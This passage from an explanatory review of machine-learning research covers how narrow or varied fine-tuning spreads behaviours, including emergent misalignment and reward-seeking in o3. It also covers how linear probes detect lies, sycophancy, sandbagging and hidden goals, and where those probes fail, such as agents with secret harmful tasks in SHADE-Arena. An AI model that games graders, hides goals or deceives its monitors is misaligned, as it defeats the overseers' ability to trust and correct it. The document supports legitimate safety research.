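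At the end of training, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, weighted by overlap. Call this set S, and let M be the set of strategies that work on the target. The chance of choosing a working strategy becomes

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x')}{\pi_0(S \mid x')}$$

In the example, S contains a and b, which have a total probability of 0.8. The outcome depends on which strategies the target requires:

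| Strategies that work on the target | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only a | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| a and b | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Only c | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training can therefore improve performance on one target and ruin it on another. The effect on a given target can also depend on the model's starting probabilities. If b and c work on the target and a model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for a, b and c, its success rate falls only from 0.9 to 0.875.

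With only these three strategies, success on a target where b and c work always falls. The same training can raise one model's success on a target and lower another's only if there is a fourth strategy, d. If a and b work in training and a and c work on the target, a model that starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for a, b, c and d improves its success rate on the target from 0.6 to 0.8. A model that starts with 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

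Imitation further narrows the model's choice of strategies, because it trains the model only on those the teacher demonstrates. If the teacher always uses strategy b, the model learns to use only b, and its success on a target where only strategy a works falls from 0.5 to 0.

The theory depends on strong assumptions:

- All problems share a finite list of strategies, and the model's representation of each problem stays fixed during training.
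- The representations of different training problems don't overlap with one another, or at least are linearly independent.
- The model can learn to answer every training problem correctly, and training continues in very small steps until nothing changes.
- A penalty for moving away from the original model is present but vanishingly small. It preserves the ratio between a and b. Without it, the model would keep only the likeliest working strategy.
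- Training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the target.

Real training runs stop early and change the representations. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also used no such penalty. Nobody can measure S or M directly in a real model either, so the theory explains how opposite results are possible but doesn't predict which benchmarks will improve.

Training can suppress or amplify strategies that a model rarely uses. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen's single-try accuracy from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. This is a loss of two problems out of 30, one of which the original model had solved three times and the other once. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

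### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow task

Narrow training can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This happened about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set. The original model never did so on the selected questions. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the rate on the selected questions was about 5%.

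Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on examples in which the user requested the same insecure code for a computer-security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself. With the same amount of training, models trained on 500 distinct examples misbehaved less than models trained on 6,000, so variety also mattered.

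The training data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and don't show which one should apply elsewhere. Later work tries to explain why models learn the broader rule. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), identifies a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour, which suggests that the narrow data brought out a general character the model had already learned in pretraining. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice and found that a model can fit the data with a smaller change by learning the broad rule than by learning the narrow one. The models gave bad advice only about medicine when training also penalised changes in their behaviour on other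 subjects.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make an unrewarded behaviour more common if it tends to occur alongside a rewarded one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model where only the quality of an action affects the reward. Another trait becomes more common when it correlates positively with quality and less common when it correlates negatively. A trait that no action displays can't spread. The paper also tests the equation behind these predictions on small language models.

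*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to forecast behaviour from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. If a share π of answers show a behaviour, and their rewards are g standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds L of the behaviour change at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1 - \pi)$$

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 1% of answers starts to grow about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. The forecasts were more accurate than ones based only on how common each behaviour was at the start.

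Varied training can change which behaviours are favoured. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), present a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes one such trait, *reward-seeking*, more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and provides it.

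A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a run has 100 problems from each of ten environments, and each environment has its own trick for earning reward. Each trick works on 100 problems, while reward-seeking can work on all 1,000. With a single environment, the trick and reward-seeking would work equally often. The strategy-reweighting theory gives a similar result. If strategies a and b work in mathematics but a and c work in code, and the target overlaps equally with both domains, training on the two together leaves only a.

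In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training data makes reward-seeking dominate after training, even if it is very rare at first. This complicates the usual case for heterogeneity, which is that varied data make a trick that works in one environment less useful. A model can still satisfy every grader in training without learning what the developers wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of reward-seeking in a large commercial model, OpenAI's o3. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. The experiment shows that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test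 whether variety in the training caused the growth.

Developers can also try to make good behaviour spread. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved results on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, including gains in domains held out of training. The effects were much weaker in two newer open models. They suggest that their artificial training data may not have been good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

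## Lie and deception detectors trained on one dataset

Language models sometimes state things that they would deny in a neutral setting. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, can detect such statements with relatively little compute. Only the probe is trained, so a few hundred labelled sentences can be enough. Many probes are therefore trained on a single dataset, and they often score almost perfectly on new examples from that dataset but inconsistently on other kinds of lie.

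### How a linear probe learns

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. To train a probe, researchers run labelled text through the model, choose a layer, and take the activations at the last token or average them over the whole response. Each text i becomes a vector h_i with a label y_i of +1 or −1, such as "true" or "false". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, fit a standard logistic regression to these vectors:

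$$\min_{\theta,\, b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i(\theta^\top h_i + b)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The weights θ define a direction in activation space, b shifts the cut-off, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score of a new text is θ·h + b, which takes very little computation.

The labels can come from true and false statements, from the model's own right and wrong answers, or from *instruction pairs*. In an instruction pair, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers give the same factual statement as the model's response in both cases. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot use the truth of the statement. Strictly speaking, the probe learns to tell which instruction the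 model received.

Several concepts can fit a single training dataset equally well. In instruction pairs, an intention to deceive always occurs with playing a deceptive role. In a set of true and false statements, the true ones may also be the ones the model finds more likely. Activations also have many dimensions, which makes the problem worse. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that many directions fit a training set with fewer examples than dimensions. Natarajan and colleagues' sets of facts have about 200 statements each, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 3,584 activations per token in each layer. This is the same identification problem as with shape and colour, except that the candidates are directions.

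A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are only two activations. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is +2 when the model is following its instructions and −2 when it isn't. In training, the model follows its instructions exactly when it tells the truth. Logistic regression then gives the second activation twice the weight of the first, because its values for the two classes are twice as far apart. With weights of 1 and 2, the scores are:

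| Truth and instruction-following in the target | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go together | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 5 or −3 | 3 or −5 | 0.75 |
| Always opposed | −3 | 3 | 0 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the scores carry information about the label but rank the examples in the wrong order, because the probe tracks a feature whose relation to the label is reversed in the target dataset. Flipping the sign of a probe that scores 0.28 would raise its AUROC to 0.72. But knowing that the sign needs flipping requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and the flipped probe would fail on the dataset it was trained on.

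Al Zami and colleagues report an extreme case from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by models. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, despite having been shown to know it. An instruction-pair probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that the probes differed most in the make-up of their training data. Many of them tracked concepts that merely accompany truth in that data, such as compliance with instructions. The paper calls for training data in which truth varies independently of such concepts. Adding more examples of the same kind would not achieve this.

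### Two transfer experiments

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven sets of questions. Probes trained on one of the three factual-recall sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on the other two. Probes transferred poorly to and from the biology and mathematics sets, and accuracy dropped a lot for most other pairs of training and test sets.

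Training on the six other tasks together did not solve the problem. Neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes or a more complex detector with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them. A single probe trained on all seven tasks, including the target, did almost as well as one trained on the target alone.

The results also varied widely between unseen tasks. The researchers wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task absent from training. With the usual cut-off, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but 69% at the 80th percentile. A cautious method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

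In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They also studied two unusual kinds of lie. In *sycophantic* lies, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In *expectation-inverted* lies, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. The table gives their main transfer results for Llama-3.3-70B.

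| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All domains | Each domain | About as good as the best single-domain probe |

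The dataset's definition of a lie helps explain the 0.28. The expectation-inverted training data label true statements as lies, while the five truth types label false statements as lies. A probe that partly learns "true statements are lies" will therefore rank ordinary statements backwards. Some of this failure comes from a change in what the label means (a concept shift), and that part is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

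### Shared and domain-specific directions

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. Ying and colleagues answer that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that no shared direction exists, since training on one domain may miss it. They propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality. Within one domain, all of these directions separate true statements from false ones, so an ordinary probe learns a mixture of them.

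To look for both general and domain-specific directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing the more general directions, they trained new probes on single domains. Most of these still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. How the model was trained also matters. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version, so post-training seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

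The two papers also disagree about how to compare directions. Azizian and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between two probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was mostly below 0.5 and had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so many of these probes may be more alike than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Ying and colleagues found pairs with a cosine near zero that transferred almost perfectly, because activations vary along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions and the rest hardly affect the scores. They weight the dimensions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

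$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on that data, a probe that correlates with B must do well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the target, so it cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels.

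The success of joint training is limited evidence for a common concept, because a sum of unrelated directions can also work on every training domain. Suppose two tasks have perpendicular truth directions, and on each task the true answers score three standard deviations higher along that task's own direction. Each task's probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own task and 0.5 on the other. Adding the two directions gives a single probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on both tasks, but 0.5 on a third task whose truth direction is perpendicular to both.

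Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller model's activations along domain-specific directions usually made it favour correct answers slightly more, while pushing along the general direction made it favour them less. They suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones. Their joint probe was also trained on examples from every domain in the test. Azizian and colleagues did leave the target task out of training, and their joint probes failed, though the probes had only six tasks to learn from.

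In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide more direct evidence that narrow data can contain a useful direction that training misses. They trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations in role-playing scenarios. The probe scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it wrote a misleading report about the trade, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*). They then split the role-playing activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small subset to retrain the probe on.

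| Components used | Misleading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model judged general | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

In every row, the probe's weights came from role-playing data alone. The choice of which components to keep relied on either target labels or a language model's reading of the examples that activated each component most and least. Five components appeared in the best subsets for more than one of the three targets. Random subsets of the same sizes would give three or four, so there is little sign that one set serves every kind of deception. However, several components may carry similar information, in which case the overlap would understate what the targets share.

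### The case for specialised detectors

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the training facts, the layer and the tokens used. They estimated how much of the variance in the probes' performance each choice explained, and repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
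| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, which the prompts vary, and not the content of the statements. This is plausible, but each choice's share depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The prompts ranged from white lies to forgery, whereas every training set consisted of short factual statements, so a small share for "training facts" doesn't show that training data matter little. Averages over test sets can also hide large effects on one of them. The layer has a small share here, but the kind of probe that scored 0.12 for Al Zami and colleagues ranked the same lies well when they applied it to a middle layer instead.

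The evidence for specialised probes comes from ten test datasets. A probe with the usual honest and deceptive prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset, from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, raised the average to 0.797. The gain was greatest on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, where a probe about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the usual probe. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company. The usual probe marked a truthful answer as deceptive, possibly because the answer went against the role.

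The 0.797 average comes from picking the best probe for each test set after seeing the results, which would raise the average somewhat even if all the probes were equally good. Two checks suggest that the differences are partly real. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the usual one on 12 of them and was among the top three on eight.

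The sixteen types of deception may not involve sixteen different mechanisms, though. The probes' scores fell into four groups, and the six probes in one group, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave very similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the specialised probes partly detect a shared signal, but they still recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them most and build probes for those.

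### The case for broad training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Some transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something the model has good reason to believe, usually because the transcript itself establishes it, and the others don't. The researchers made about three quarters of the transcripts by taking an existing dataset and adding a question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, followed by a reply that is either true or false.

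The main test, SHADE-Arena, was quite different from most of the training data. In it, an AI agent performs an ordinary task, and in half of the runs it also has secret instructions to do a harmful one. After each step, the researchers add a question about whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for, and compare the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a similar test with system-administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

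Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on three large models, using either 39,000 transcripts or all 152,980 available for training. AUROC was higher with the larger set for all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the gain was statistically clear in nine. The gain was at most 0.026 in 11 combinations and 0.175 in the other.

Variety itself helped less than the paper's argument might suggest. With the number of transcripts fixed at 6,000, using several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed average AUROC by no more than 0.005. No family had 39,000 transcripts, so the experiment could not test a dataset of that size from a single family. The families also have a lot in common. Nineteen of the 28 use added follow-up questions, as do the tests, so even a few families may teach the probe most of what it needs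 for that format.

The probes also did much worse on the smallest language models. On Kimi K3, the two probe designs that combine information across layers and tokens scored 0.98, while a set of linear probes scored 0.89. On the other large models, scores differed little between designs.

FIBS probes also detected some lies that a reader could not recognise from the transcript. For false answers about topics that are politically sensitive in China, AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers also tested eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed assumptions about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that gave wrong answers to mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the last model may not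 believe it has the goal when it denies it.

The probe's hidden-goal results are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, which is to ask the model whether it told the truth and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probe had 0.908. With the cut-off set to flag 2% of honest denials, the probe caught about 40% of the lies in the median case.

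### Many kinds of deception, or narrow datasets

A detector trained on a wide range of lies should work on a new kind if the datasets are merely too narrow, but fail if deception is many unrelated things. FIBS is the strongest evidence that the datasets are too narrow, because its probes learned mostly from short artificial conversations and then worked on long agent transcripts. Yoo and Skapars' result also supports this view, since even a single narrow dataset contained directions that transferred. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found count less against it than their paper's title implies, because they predicted whether answers were correct, and a model can give a wrong answer without lying.

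Training on broad data doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Probes trained on ordinary truths missed most sycophantic lies, and some hidden goals were hard to detect even with FIBS. Some of the apparent variety also comes from differences in how datasets define a lie. One dataset counts a true statement as a lie if the user expected a false one, while another counts only statements the model believes to be false. However much data a detector is trained on, it can't satisfy conflicting labels with one rule unless it can tell which definition applies.

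A detector can also score well on a new dataset because of how the replies are worded. In the Liars' Bench data on hazardous questions, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks for such denials has an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest replies that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions based on deceptive and honest role-play had beaten single-dataset probes on three of four models, but with identical wording they mostly did no better than random directions. A direction based on whether the model knows the answer separated lies from honest replies clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. Detecting this kind of lie seems to require information about whether the model knows the answer, which ordinary examples of deception don't isolate.

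The evidence therefore favours starting with broad training and adding specialised probes for known gaps. Where labelled examples of the relevant lies exist, training on them works better. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets when trained on part of the dataset they were tested on, compared with 0.797 from matching prompts. A better test of the two views would leave out each kind of deception from training in turn, keep the number of training examples fixed, and match the wording of lies and honest replies in the test.
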